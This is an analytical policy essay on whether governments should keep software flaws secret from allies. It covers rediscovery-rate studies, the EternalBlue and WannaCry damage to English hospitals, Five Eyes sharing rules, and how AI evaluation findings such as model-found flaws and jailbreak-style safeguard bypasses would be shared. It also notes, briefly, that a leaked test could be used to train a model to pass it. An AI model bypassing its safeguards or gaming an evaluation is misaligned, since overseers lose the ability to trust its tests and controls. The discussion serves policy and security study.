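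Two groups of researchers published estimates in 2017, and people on each side of the debate have quoted the one that suits them.

RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits, which they code-named BUSBY. They considered its collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. The group showed them 207 of its roughly 230 exploits and held back the newest as too sensitive, according to The Intercept (2017). The researchers then checked whether anyone had made the underlying flaws public.

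By March 2016, after 14 years of collecting, about 40% of the flaws had become public. The researchers divided the 14 years into one-year periods and calculated what share of the stock outsiders had found and disclosed in each. The median was 5.76%, or 0.87% when they used 90-day periods. The annual figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than the median. A government that plans on losing about one flaw in seventeen each year could therefore lose a much larger share in some years.

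*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records instead of a private stockpile of flaws. It covered 2,679 reports of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and OpenSSL. For 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%, it found at least one duplicate report from a different person or organisation. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, the records list a single discoverer for Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other.

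Many accounts give this paper's result as 15% to 20%, which is the range from its first version. That version, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws, as Naked Security reported at the time. The researchers then rechecked the Chrome records by hand and found that some "duplicates" came from Google's own automated testing software and others from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They published the lower figures in October 2017.

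Herr and colleagues also removed a more striking claim. In the July version, they had applied their rediscovery rates to an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws and suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the American government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. In the revised paper, they wrote that nobody outside government knew enough about the stock to support a strong claim.

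### Why the results differ

Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, whereas RAND put the share of flaws rediscovered within 90 days below 1%.

Much of this probably comes from the choice of flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted exploits that would work in real operations, and about 60% of their collection affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and whose makers pay outsiders to report bugs. RAND suggested that people who build private exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques from people who report them. For example, automated testing tends to find different flaws than an expert reading code does.

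The two teams also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery when a flaw in one private collection became public. Herr's team counted any two independent reports to the vendor. This method misses rediscoveries made after the patch came out, because nobody earns a reward for reporting a flaw that already has a fix. But the data included only flaws that somebody had found and reported, so it left out the flaws that are hardest to find.

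Neither team could count the cases a defence ministry would fear most, in which a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. RAND's data would still show such a flaw as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly says that critics of the process worry about something slightly different from how often zero-days become public. The Shadow Brokers leak offers a little evidence about real NSA flaws. Herr and colleagues mention in a footnote that, of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been found in use elsewhere and patched. They warn against reading much into that 20%, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock of flaws leaked.

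### From one year to several

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a retained flaw in any given year is r, and that it stays the same from year to year. The chance that the flaw is still secret after one year is 1 − r, and after t years it is (1 − r)^t. So the chance that someone has found it by then is

1 − (1 − r)^t

For RAND's rate over five years, this gives 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%.

| Annual rate | Origin of the rate | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years |
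|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49% | 74% |
| 15% | Their first version, lower figure | 56% | 80% |
| 20% | Their first version, higher figure | 67% | 89% |

A government that keeps four flaws secret for five years should expect to lose about one of them even at the lowest rate, and two or three at the higher rates.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate. At 5.7% a year, it gives 56% over 14 years, but only 40% of the flaws in RAND's data had become public. This may be partly because the group acquired many of its exploits late in the period, which gave outsiders less time to find the flaws. The study also found that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, which looks worse for the holder, though some of these failed only because a software upgrade happened to remove the flaw.

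Compounding the 12.7% rate is even harder to justify, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and the rate then levelled off. Easy flaws may be rediscovered quickly while hard ones go unnoticed for years. If so, a retained flaw is most dangerous at the start, and an annual review would come too late to catch that.

### The cost that falls on allies

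A government that keeps a flaw secret can judge the odds correctly and still make a decision that is bad for its allies, because much of the damage will happen in other countries. In an illustration with invented numbers, keeping the flaw is worth 10 to the government, and there is a 0.25 chance that it leaks or someone rediscovers it. RAND's rate gives about that chance for rediscovery alone over five years. If either happens, the damage will be 20 at home and 40 to allies.

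The holder compares its gain of 10 to an expected loss at home of 0.25 × 20, or 5, and keeps the flaw secret. If the holder and its allies decided together, they would compare the same 10 to an expected loss of 0.25 × 60, or 15, and disclose it. The decisions differ because the holder leaves out the allies' 40, not because anyone acted carelessly or in bad faith.

Timing can also divide allies. With these values, the holder does best to keep the flaw secret until the chance of losing control of it reaches one half, but the group does best if the secrecy ends at one in six. At RAND's rate, the chance reaches one in six after about three years and one half after nearly twelve. At 12.7% a year, it reaches those levels after sixteen months and five years. Between those two points, staying silent would still serve the holder's own interests, but its allies would be right to object.

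A defender of retention could fairly object that the illustration leaves out the intelligence that allies receive from the flaw. If that intelligence were worth more than 5 to the allies, the total benefit would exceed 15 and the group would keep the flaw secret too. But an ally that doesn't know the flaw exists can't judge whether the intelligence is worth the risk to its hospitals.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

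The best-documented example of harm to an ally began with a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA built an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, that could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and collected an extraordinary amount of intelligence. One compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

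Then the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers advertised a set of stolen Windows tools in January 2017. The agency warned Microsoft after it learned of the theft. Microsoft postponed its usual February updates and issued a patch on 14 March, but only for the versions of Windows it still supported. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted each computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries before a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted it by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

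The worm disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital trusts and infected nearly 600 family doctors' practices, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Some hospitals diverted ambulances. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. The Department of Health later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. Researchers at Imperial College London found that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions that week than in normal weeks and lost activity worth £5.9 million, but found no increase in deaths.

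Late patching contributed a lot to this. In March and again in April, the health service's technology agency had told trusts to install the patch. The auditors found that every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Hospitals that had followed the instructions were protected, regardless of how long the NSA had kept the flaw secret.

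The NSA also bears some of the blame, because if it had reported the flaw when it first built the exploit, hospitals would have had about five years to install the patch instead of two months. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so an early enough warning would have brought a routine fix for those machines too. Instead, Microsoft released an emergency patch for XP only once WannaCry was spreading.

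In June 2017 a second attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. It started in Ukraine and spread to companies including Maersk, the Danish shipping line. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion and blamed Russia. The NSA, which had gathered intelligence with the flaw for five years, paid for none of this damage. It's not publicly known whether the agency had told GCHQ, its closest partner, about the flaw.

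### More flaws, found faster

The 2017 estimates date from when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill, and AI models have changed that. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised version of its Claude model. They found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, many of critical severity, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. A Microsoft tool it describes took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux. Monthly disclosures of flaws from all sources roughly doubled in the first half of the year.

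The number of findings credited to AI is an uncertain measure of how many new flaws it is uncovering. One of the celebrated finds of Anthropic's Mythos was a known flaw that was already in the model's training data, according to a summary by Resilient Cyber. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, tried Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and judged the results no more advanced than those of existing tools. But doubts about one model don't change the overall trend in AI's discovery of flaws.

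A government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it, because everyone now searches in a similar way. RAND had suggested that public researchers seldom found the flaws held by private exploit builders because the two groups used different techniques. That protection weakens if a spy agency, a software company and a criminal gang all give the same code to similar models. Herr and his co-authors counted two parties finding the same flaw with the same testing tool as a rediscovery, and noted that attackers are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. Old flaws also look less safe to keep secret than they did. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes AI as dredging up decades of vulnerabilities in months.

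A speaker told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy that in 2026 Google's threat researchers reported the first case they had seen of an attacker using AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

Researchers haven't published a new rediscovery rate to replace those from 2017, so the size of the change is a guess. If the annual rate rose to 50%, the holder in the earlier illustration would reach its own limit after one year, even without counting its allies. A yearly review would then be barely frequent enough to protect the holder's own interests.

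A government that keeps a flaw secret may have little time to use it. Researchers using AI models, including OpenAI's, found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites, and told its maintainers in August 2026. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without a password, so the maintainers kept them secret and spent two months preparing a fix with OpenAI and outside experts. Amazon nevertheless saw someone trying to exploit them four days before they became public in October, according to *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. That person may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone involved. In either case, the secret had lasted about two months, far less than the five years a government might have hoped to use the flaws.

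AI may also make any single flaw less valuable to the agency holding it, since an agency that can find a replacement in a week gives up less by reporting the one it has. This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on concern for allies, so it may win over agencies that the older arguments didn't persuade. It is weaker for flaws in well-defended targets, where a replacement could still be hard to find.

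### The argument from slow patching

A serious objection to treating disclosure as the remedy is that vendors can publish patches faster than their customers install them, and attackers can do plenty of damage with publicly known flaws. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, according to one study that Times Leader cites, and many still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. If slow patching is the larger danger, a few dozen secret flaws at the NSA are a small part of the problem, and governments would protect more people by helping them install patches.

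Disclosure can make matters worse for a while, even when researchers handle it well, as they did with the PHP flaws. Within days of the announcement, attackers were using the flaws to break into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Six European countries took some government websites offline, and the NSA advised organisations that couldn't fix their sites at once to do the same.

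Installing so many patches in a hurry also breaks things. The director of national intelligence told Fox Business that an internal NSA communications system went down in November 2026 while the agency was patching a flaw found with AI. Senator Mark Warner linked other outages that month to the pressure to patch everything at once, though some of the companies gave unrelated causes. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects a partial return to the early 2000s, when flaws in widespread software caused the major incidents. He recalls that the investment bank where he worked in 2003 cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched against a worm.

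According to Google's researchers, hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws found in the first half of 2026, so most disclosures did not lead to attacks.

Slow patching is a weak reason to keep a flaw secret. A hospital that needs two months to install a patch can't start until one exists, and keeping the flaw secret delays the patch. Intelligence services also lose less by disclosing a flaw when patching is slow, because many of their targets are slow too, and the flaw can stay useful for months after the vendor has fixed it. The argument for secrecy is strongest for widely used software whose owners can't update it at all, such as the code inside some medical devices. Publishing details of those flaws may help only the attackers, and privately warning the owners could be better.

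### Proposals for changing the process

By 2016, campaigners for reform had proposed that agencies submit every flaw for review individually, publish regular reports, and disclose within a short time every flaw they kept secret. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two security consultants who had worked for intelligence agencies, called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea", Fortune reported. A fixed time limit would indeed apply equally to a flaw in every phone in the world and a flaw in a single model of radar. In 2017, in the week of WannaCry, members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the review process into law, but it did not pass.

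Trey Herr drew a more modest conclusion from his research, telling CyberScoop in July 2017 that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. His estimates of the rediscovery rate fell slightly that autumn, but his reasoning still holds, and it is more persuasive the higher the rate is.

Healey and Daniel made the latest call for change in September 2026, in response to the large number of flaws they expect from AI. They recalled that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers had wanted the vendors to know. Neither man has opposed keeping flaws secret as such, which makes their case harder for the agencies to dismiss.

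The number of flaws is a practical problem for a board that meets monthly. The board would not need to review most of Glasswing's discoveries, since their finders intend to report them. But if agencies start using AI to find flaws they want to keep secret, reviewing each one would be slow, and approving them in batches would defeat the purpose of the review.

Other proposals focus on repair. The Times Leader editorial recommends that the White House give more vetted defenders access to the best models and that federal purchasing rules require automatic security updates. The government has already set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the reporting and repair of AI-found flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Faster repair would also help allies, but not with flaws the government has decided not to report. For those, the simplest change would be to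 make the board count expected damage abroad as well as at home. The board would then need to know which foreign hospitals and ministries use the flawed product, but their governments could tell it only if they knew which product to look for.

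## What do allied intelligence services share, and what do they hold back?

If an ally hears about a retained flaw at all, it will probably be through its intelligence service. The closest intelligence alliance is the Five Eyes, which joins the signals-intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These agencies share most of what they intercept without being asked. But they withhold some methods from each other, and a service that receives a secret usually can't pass it on.

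### The UKUSA agreement

The alliance grew out of the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. The agreement was still the foundation of their cooperation when they published its early documents, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

The NSA's declassified file *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a revised text that NSA and GCHQ officials informally agreed in October 1956, before their governments had formally approved it. It covers communications intelligence, what a service learns by intercepting foreign messages. Each side gives the other all the intercepts, finished reports and technical material it acquires, "continuously, currently, and without request". Sharing without request helps the recipient a great deal, because a service can't ask for material it doesn't know exists.

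The agreement allows exceptions, with a stricter rule for results than for methods. If the NSA decodes a Soviet telegram, it can withhold the contents only if Britain agrees to exclude that work from the exchange. It can keep a new technique for breaking the code to itself whenever its "special interests so require", as long as it notifies GCHQ. The notice must describe the withheld information well enough to convey its significance, but the agency withholding it decides whether the description is adequate.

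The difference goes back to the original negotiations. Sir Edward Travis, who led the British codebreakers, came to Washington in 1945 with authority to arrange complete collaboration. According to NSA's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting of Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board* (1945), he warned that any exception could only lead to suspicion. The US Navy insisted on its freedom to withhold methods, and Travis was willing to accept that if London approved. An American general then suggested that either side should also be able to withhold results just by giving notice, since the two might not always agree. A colonel replied that requiring agreement would push them to settle their differences, and the meeting kept that requirement for results.

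The compromise lasted at least a decade. The draft both sides approved that day, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), has almost the same wording on results and methods as the 1956 revision. The signed 1946 text on results, as quoted in a legal filing in the GUARDINT archive, also matches.

Australia had weaker terms than Britain, which could expect the NSA to tell it when it was withholding something. In the 1950s the NSA exchanged material directly with a centre in Melbourne that Britain, Australia and New Zealand staffed together. The exchange was supposed to be complete, but in special circumstances either side could withhold material "at its discretion", and the text doesn't require it to tell the other side.

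### What the agreement leaves out

These rules don't clearly cover software flaws. The messages that the NSA collects by exploiting a flaw are a result, but the flaw itself looks more like part of a method. If so, GCHQ would receive a Russian ministry's intercepted messages but might get only a vague notice about how the NSA obtained them. Such a notice wouldn't help British ministries that use the same software protect themselves. The drafters in 1956 weren't thinking about software, and no public document shows how the two agencies classify a flaw today. The VEP lets American agencies tell allies about a retained flaw in confidence but doesn't require them to.

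No passage in the released 1956 text of the UKUSA agreement forbids the partners from spying on each other, although press reports such as Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* have described the agreement as a promise not to. The text's definition of a foreign country excludes the United States and the Commonwealth, but this only puts the partners' own communications outside the exchange. NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), an extract from a draft directive that Edward Snowden leaked, describes policies under which each country could collect the communications of the other's citizens on its own. The draft doesn't prove that the NSA adopted those policies.

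Either side can leave the agreement at any time by giving notice, and the released text sets no penalty for a partner that withholds more than it admits. The liaison officers each country posts to the other's agency provide a partial check. They can normally go anywhere in the agency that produces communications intelligence, except the parts holding material the host won't exchange.

The current Five Eyes agreement is secret. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes a lawsuit in which the campaign group obtained some appendices from as late as 1961, but not the current text. The rules may have changed a good deal since 1961.

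### One report and three services

Suppose the NSA learns that Chinese hackers are breaking into a model of office router through a zero-day. Before the NSA shares its report, American officials mark it to show who may read it. *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out these markings.

NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") is the strictest marking for foreign release. It bars sharing a report with any foreign government unless the agency that produced it consents. A "REL TO" marking lists the countries that may have a copy. "DISPLAY ONLY" lets officials from the listed countries see the report but not keep a copy.

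In this example the NSA marks the report for release to Britain and adds ORCON, the American marking for originator control. GCHQ reads the report and realises that German ministries use the same router. Germany is a NATO ally of both countries but isn't on the release list, so GCHQ can't tell the German service unless the NSA agrees. If the Germans ask GCHQ directly whether the router is safe, GCHQ has to answer without revealing the report.

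The rule on third countries also appears in a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, which Privacy International obtained. The recipient of information may not release it to a third government without approval, or use it for any purpose other than the one given. On a strict reading, if the NSA sent the report so that GCHQ could watch the hackers, GCHQ would need permission even to use it to replace British routers. The recipient must also respect any trade secrets the information contains.

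GCHQ can ask the NSA for permission to warn Germany about attacks the NSA has discovered. The NSA might refuse, or it might write a shorter version of its report, called a tearline, that leaves out how it learned of the attacks. A German ministry may only need to know which routers to replace and how soon.

The originator-control part of ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* specifically covers assessments of cyber vulnerabilities. When one American agency asks another for permission to pass on a controlled report, it should get an answer within three days, or generally seven if the originator explains the delay. Urgent requests get an answer within 24 hours. A refusal must include written reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. These rules bind American agencies but do not give GCHQ the same deadlines or a right of appeal, so it is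 hard to say how long a request from GCHQ would take.

Originators have good reasons to want this control. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him that later reached the United States. American officials detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. But governments have also applied the rule to their own oversight bodies, so an inspector may need a foreign agency's consent to see the intelligence it shared.

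### Why services share, and why they hold back

No service can watch everything, and a partner may have a better listening post, more linguists or an informant in the right place. Byman (2025), in an essay for CSIS, credits the Five Eyes with better collection and analysis and a fairer division of work. He finds that the United States shared much more with its allies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but he still calls intelligence sharing in general slow and incomplete.

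The political scientist James Igoe Walsh treats the exchange of intelligence as a trade between states that can't fully check on each other. According to a CIA review of his book, the seller has to worry about whether the buyer will protect the secret, while the buyer can't be sure it is true. Walsh's answer is a hierarchy in which a dominant state makes most of the important decisions and monitors the others, which accept less independence in return for intelligence, aid or protection. For example, the UKUSA papers show that Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept common rules for handling intercepts, and that cooperation would continue only if they followed them.

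Hierarchy among allies makes it easier to share secrets, but it also gives the dominant state something to withdraw. Byman reports that some allies fear Washington will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions. They could have that fear even if their intelligence officers had good relations.

Other scholars give more weight to trust between officers, who may work together for years. If trust matters more, sharing should continue when politicians quarrel. If interests matter more, it should stop once a government sees an advantage in stopping it. The evidence doesn't settle which matters more. The study *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* criticizes scholars for having long described individual cases without developing general explanations.

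Under the written American policy, ODNI's *ICD 403*, agencies share intelligence with foreigners only when they can expect "an identifiable benefit" to the United States. A warning that would help only the ally doesn't obviously pass this test, although an official could argue that a safer ally also benefits the United States.

Fear of leaks discourages sharing even between allies with the same interests. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* records concern in Congress that a hostile service could break into a partner's telecommunications network. Services have to protect their sources too, because a report can reveal an informant or an exploit even if nobody leaks it. The Atlantic Council also blames the division of American intelligence among many agencies for limiting sharing. The agency that produced the material can veto its release,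 but another agency may be the one that understands what the ally needs.

### The nuclear break, 1946 to 1958

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. But on 1 August 1946, less than five months after the two countries signed UKUSA, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended atomic cooperation with all other countries, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the two leaders' secret wartime promises. A British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had been caught that year passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, which strengthened the argument for tight control.

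Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It had to repeat work the Americans had already done, some of it with British help. The two governments arranged limited exchanges, but talks about a fuller partnership broke down in 1950 after another physicist from the British wartime team, Klaus Fuchs, confessed to spying for Moscow.

By 1958 Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed the US government. Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it took effect on 4 August.

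Throughout those twelve years, American and British codebreakers kept exchanging intercepts. Close cooperation in one field is therefore a poor guide to what allies will share in another. The break also suggests that states are more likely to give an ally a secret once the ally can nearly do without it. Sputnik could also explain the timing, since it gave the Americans their own reasons to want help, but the condition that Congress wrote into the law is hard to explain any other way.

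### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign-intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They weakened many of its machines so that their codebreakers could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in February 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies.

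The customers included Iran and several Latin American military governments, but also Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all of which were in NATO for some or all of that time. According to the histories, the Americans' willingness to spy on nearly all their allies disturbed the Germans. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA carried on until 2018. A few other governments, including Britain's, knew about the operation or received intelligence from it.

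Crypto AG is the closest historical parallel to keeping a software flaw secret from allies. Its owners knew about a defect in a product that friendly governments relied on, and they benefited as long as nobody fixed it. Italy was an ally and received American intelligence on other subjects, but the owners could hardly warn it about the machines while they were reading its messages.

The comparison is limited, though, because the CIA and the BND put the weaknesses there deliberately, whereas an agency that discovers a flaw in a browser only leaves it in place. It's also unclear how much harm the customers suffered beyond having the owners read their messages. No public evidence shows how many other services found the same weaknesses, and any that did would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

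### Suspensions in 2025

On 5 March 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. President Trump had quarrelled publicly with President Zelensky at the White House a few days earlier. The American government also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through a contractor. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg described the pause as a way to get Ukraine's attention.

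The United States resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukrainian forces had depended on American intelligence to find targets and detect incoming missiles. They lost ground in the Russian region of Kursk during the pause, but a Russian offensive was already under way there, so it's difficult to say how much the pause contributed. The pause was clearly a way of bargaining, since Washington had no new fear that Ukraine would leak secrets and restored access as soon as Ukraine agreed to the ceasefire.

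In August CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had ordered agencies to use the NOFORN marking to withhold intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations from all foreign governments, including the other Five Eyes members. The order reportedly covered only that subject, and other exchanges continued.

Weaker partners can also withhold intelligence. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun to attack such boats, and British officials reportedly thought the strikes were illegal and didn't want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters. If CNN was right, Britain withheld the information because of how its ally would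 use it, not because it feared a leak, and the American strikes continued anyway.

### Which AI findings would travel

These habits are only a rough guide to what governments will do with AI findings, but they suggest that governments will share results more widely than methods. The United States would probably tell Britain that a new model can break into a widely used browser. It would be slower to hand over the prompts and software that made the model do it, since a recipient could use those to attack someone. A safeguard bypass is nearly all method, so an agency would have trouble removing the dangerous part and still having something useful to share. A finding about unwanted behaviour should be easier to share, unless the test itself is secret.

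An agency that is exploiting a finding against a partner won't tell that partner about it, as Crypto AG's customers discovered. It will probably tell only the partners that help with the operation or share in the intelligence. London might therefore receive a finding that Rome never does, and originator control would prevent London from passing it on.

Britain would probably be the first ally Washington told. It has the closest intelligence ties to the United States, and its AI Security Institute can run its own tests and offer something in return. The other Five Eyes members would come next, and wider groups would get less. *Intelligence sharing practices in international organizations* found that NATO members shared less than the alliance's official ambitions implied, partly because they were unwilling to give NATO much independence in intelligence. A large network of AI institutes could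 have the same difficulty, since members would tend to share only what they were willing to let the least trusted member see.

Allied services could share urgent warnings within a day or so. American agencies can follow ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*, and in some cases they have a duty to warn people whose lives are in danger. Sharing a finding that poses no immediate threat could take weeks, and a government could keep a finding it values for its own operations secret for years.

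The prediction about speed is the weakest of these, because no public record shows when any ally heard about a particular retained flaw. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) ranks relations with foreign services among the least publicly documented areas of American intelligence policy. Most of the detailed documents are more than sixty years old. Recent cases became public through official announcements or leaks, so the record probably overrepresents political quarrels relative to cases in which an official never sent a report.

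How freely allies can share a finding also depends on which part of a government makes it. American officials can't put an originator-control marking on unclassified information, so if CAISI finds a dangerous capability in unclassified testing, that rule doesn't stop it from telling a foreign institute, though a confidentiality agreement with the developer might. If the NSA makes the same finding in the classified process that the June 2026 order created, the intelligence rules apply from the start, and a British tester who hears about it may be unable to tell a colleague in Tokyo.

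## How far does the comparison with software flaws hold for AI findings?

The VEP exists because a government can't have a software flaw fixed and keep using the flaw for long. Only some AI findings force the same choice between use and repair, so a government needs a different reason to keep the others secret. The table compares each kind of evaluation finding on five questions, assuming the holder shares the finding with a partner state in confidence.

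| Finding | Does sharing end its use to the holder? | Who can fix it? | When will others find it? | Could the recipient misuse it? | Who else wants secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw found by a model | Only if the vendor hears of it and patches it | The software's vendor | Soon, if they run similar models | Yes, to spy or attack | The vendor, until it has a patch |
| Safeguard bypass | Only if the developer hears of it and blocks it | The model's developer, if it hosts the model | Often soon, because many people try | Yes, immediately | The developer |
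| Dangerous capability | No | Nobody fully, though the developer can restrict access | On release, or when rival models catch up | Hardly, without the method | The developer, before release |
| Unwanted behaviour | No | The developer, sometimes, by retraining | When people give the model long tasks | Rarely | The developer |
| The test itself | Yes, if it leaks to developers | The testers, by writing a new one | Seldom, for the exact questions | Yes, to train a model to pass | Other institutes that use it |

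### What the holder loses by sharing

Once a vendor patches a zero-day, the agency that was exploiting it begins to lose access. By contrast, disclosing a dangerous AI capability need not end a government's access to it. If an American agency learns that a new model can break into company networks, it can tell Britain without making the model any less capable. It can also tell the developer, which may add safeguards for the public, but a government can sometimes use a version without them, as AISI did in its 2025 tests.

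The main intelligence argument for keeping a software flaw secret is that disclosure would end its use, but this argument is weak for AI capabilities. It still has some force, because a target that hears about a model may strengthen its defences, though a general warning doesn't fix any particular flaw.

A set of test questions is much easier to spoil, because one leak to developers is enough. Patching a zero-day ends its usefulness but protects everyone who installs the patch, whereas leaking a test has no such benefit, and partners that relied on its scores also lose information. Secrecy about the test questions themselves is therefore easier to defend than secrecy about the other kinds of finding.

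The American government has kept more than its test questions secret. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for judging the cyber risks of new models, even though it was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Safety advocates objected. Semafor's writer suspected that officials had not yet settled on a method. A government could give partners an outline of such a framework without compromising the tests.

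### Who can repair a model

Software engineers can usually point to the lines of code that contain a flaw, but AI developers often can't locate a model's weaknesses so precisely, because they come from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training process. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, summarised a workshop of specialists from both fields. They wrote that fixing a weakness may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and that sometimes no repair is feasible. They expected companies to leave models with known weaknesses online and concentrate on limiting the damage.

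Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are more hopeful about safeguard bypasses. They say companies can usually fix one after learning of it, and that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class. They dispute Google's position that such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a fix. A developer can fairly quickly train a filter to catch a new kind of request, but the model behind the filter can still produce the forbidden answer.

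A model may have many more bypasses than the one an agency finds. Research has found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models. So reporting one bypass may protect the public less than reporting a typical zero-day would, but the agency that reports it also gives up less.

A dangerous capability often has no fix, because the model is working as intended, but the developer can refuse some requests, check who its users are or delay the release. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so one change there protects users in every country. In this respect it is easier to correct than a browser, whose users all have to install the patch.

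Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They can publish a safer version later, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in *Public Safety* that such a release lets a wider range of people use the model's capabilities and build more dangerous systems from them, even if the original had safeguards.

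After that kind of release, telling the developer about a finding achieves little, and much of the remaining defence consists of precautions each country takes for itself. This strengthens the argument for sharing findings with partners and weakens the argument for publishing a bypass. Before the release, the developer can still withhold the weights, so an institute that keeps a serious finding to itself for a month could miss the only chance to act on it.

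### How long the secret would last

A government that hides a capability finding can expect to keep it exclusive for months at most. After a public release, any competent tester can examine the model. Even if the developer never releases it, others will build something similar. AISI found that the leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

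Flaws found by models may not stay secret much longer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first unknown flaw discovered by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reported discoveries numbered in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, then found more than 500 in open-source software. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* credits a system from another company, AISLE, with finding all twelve flaws in a coordinated OpenSSL release in January 2026. People had already examined that code about as closely as any in the world.

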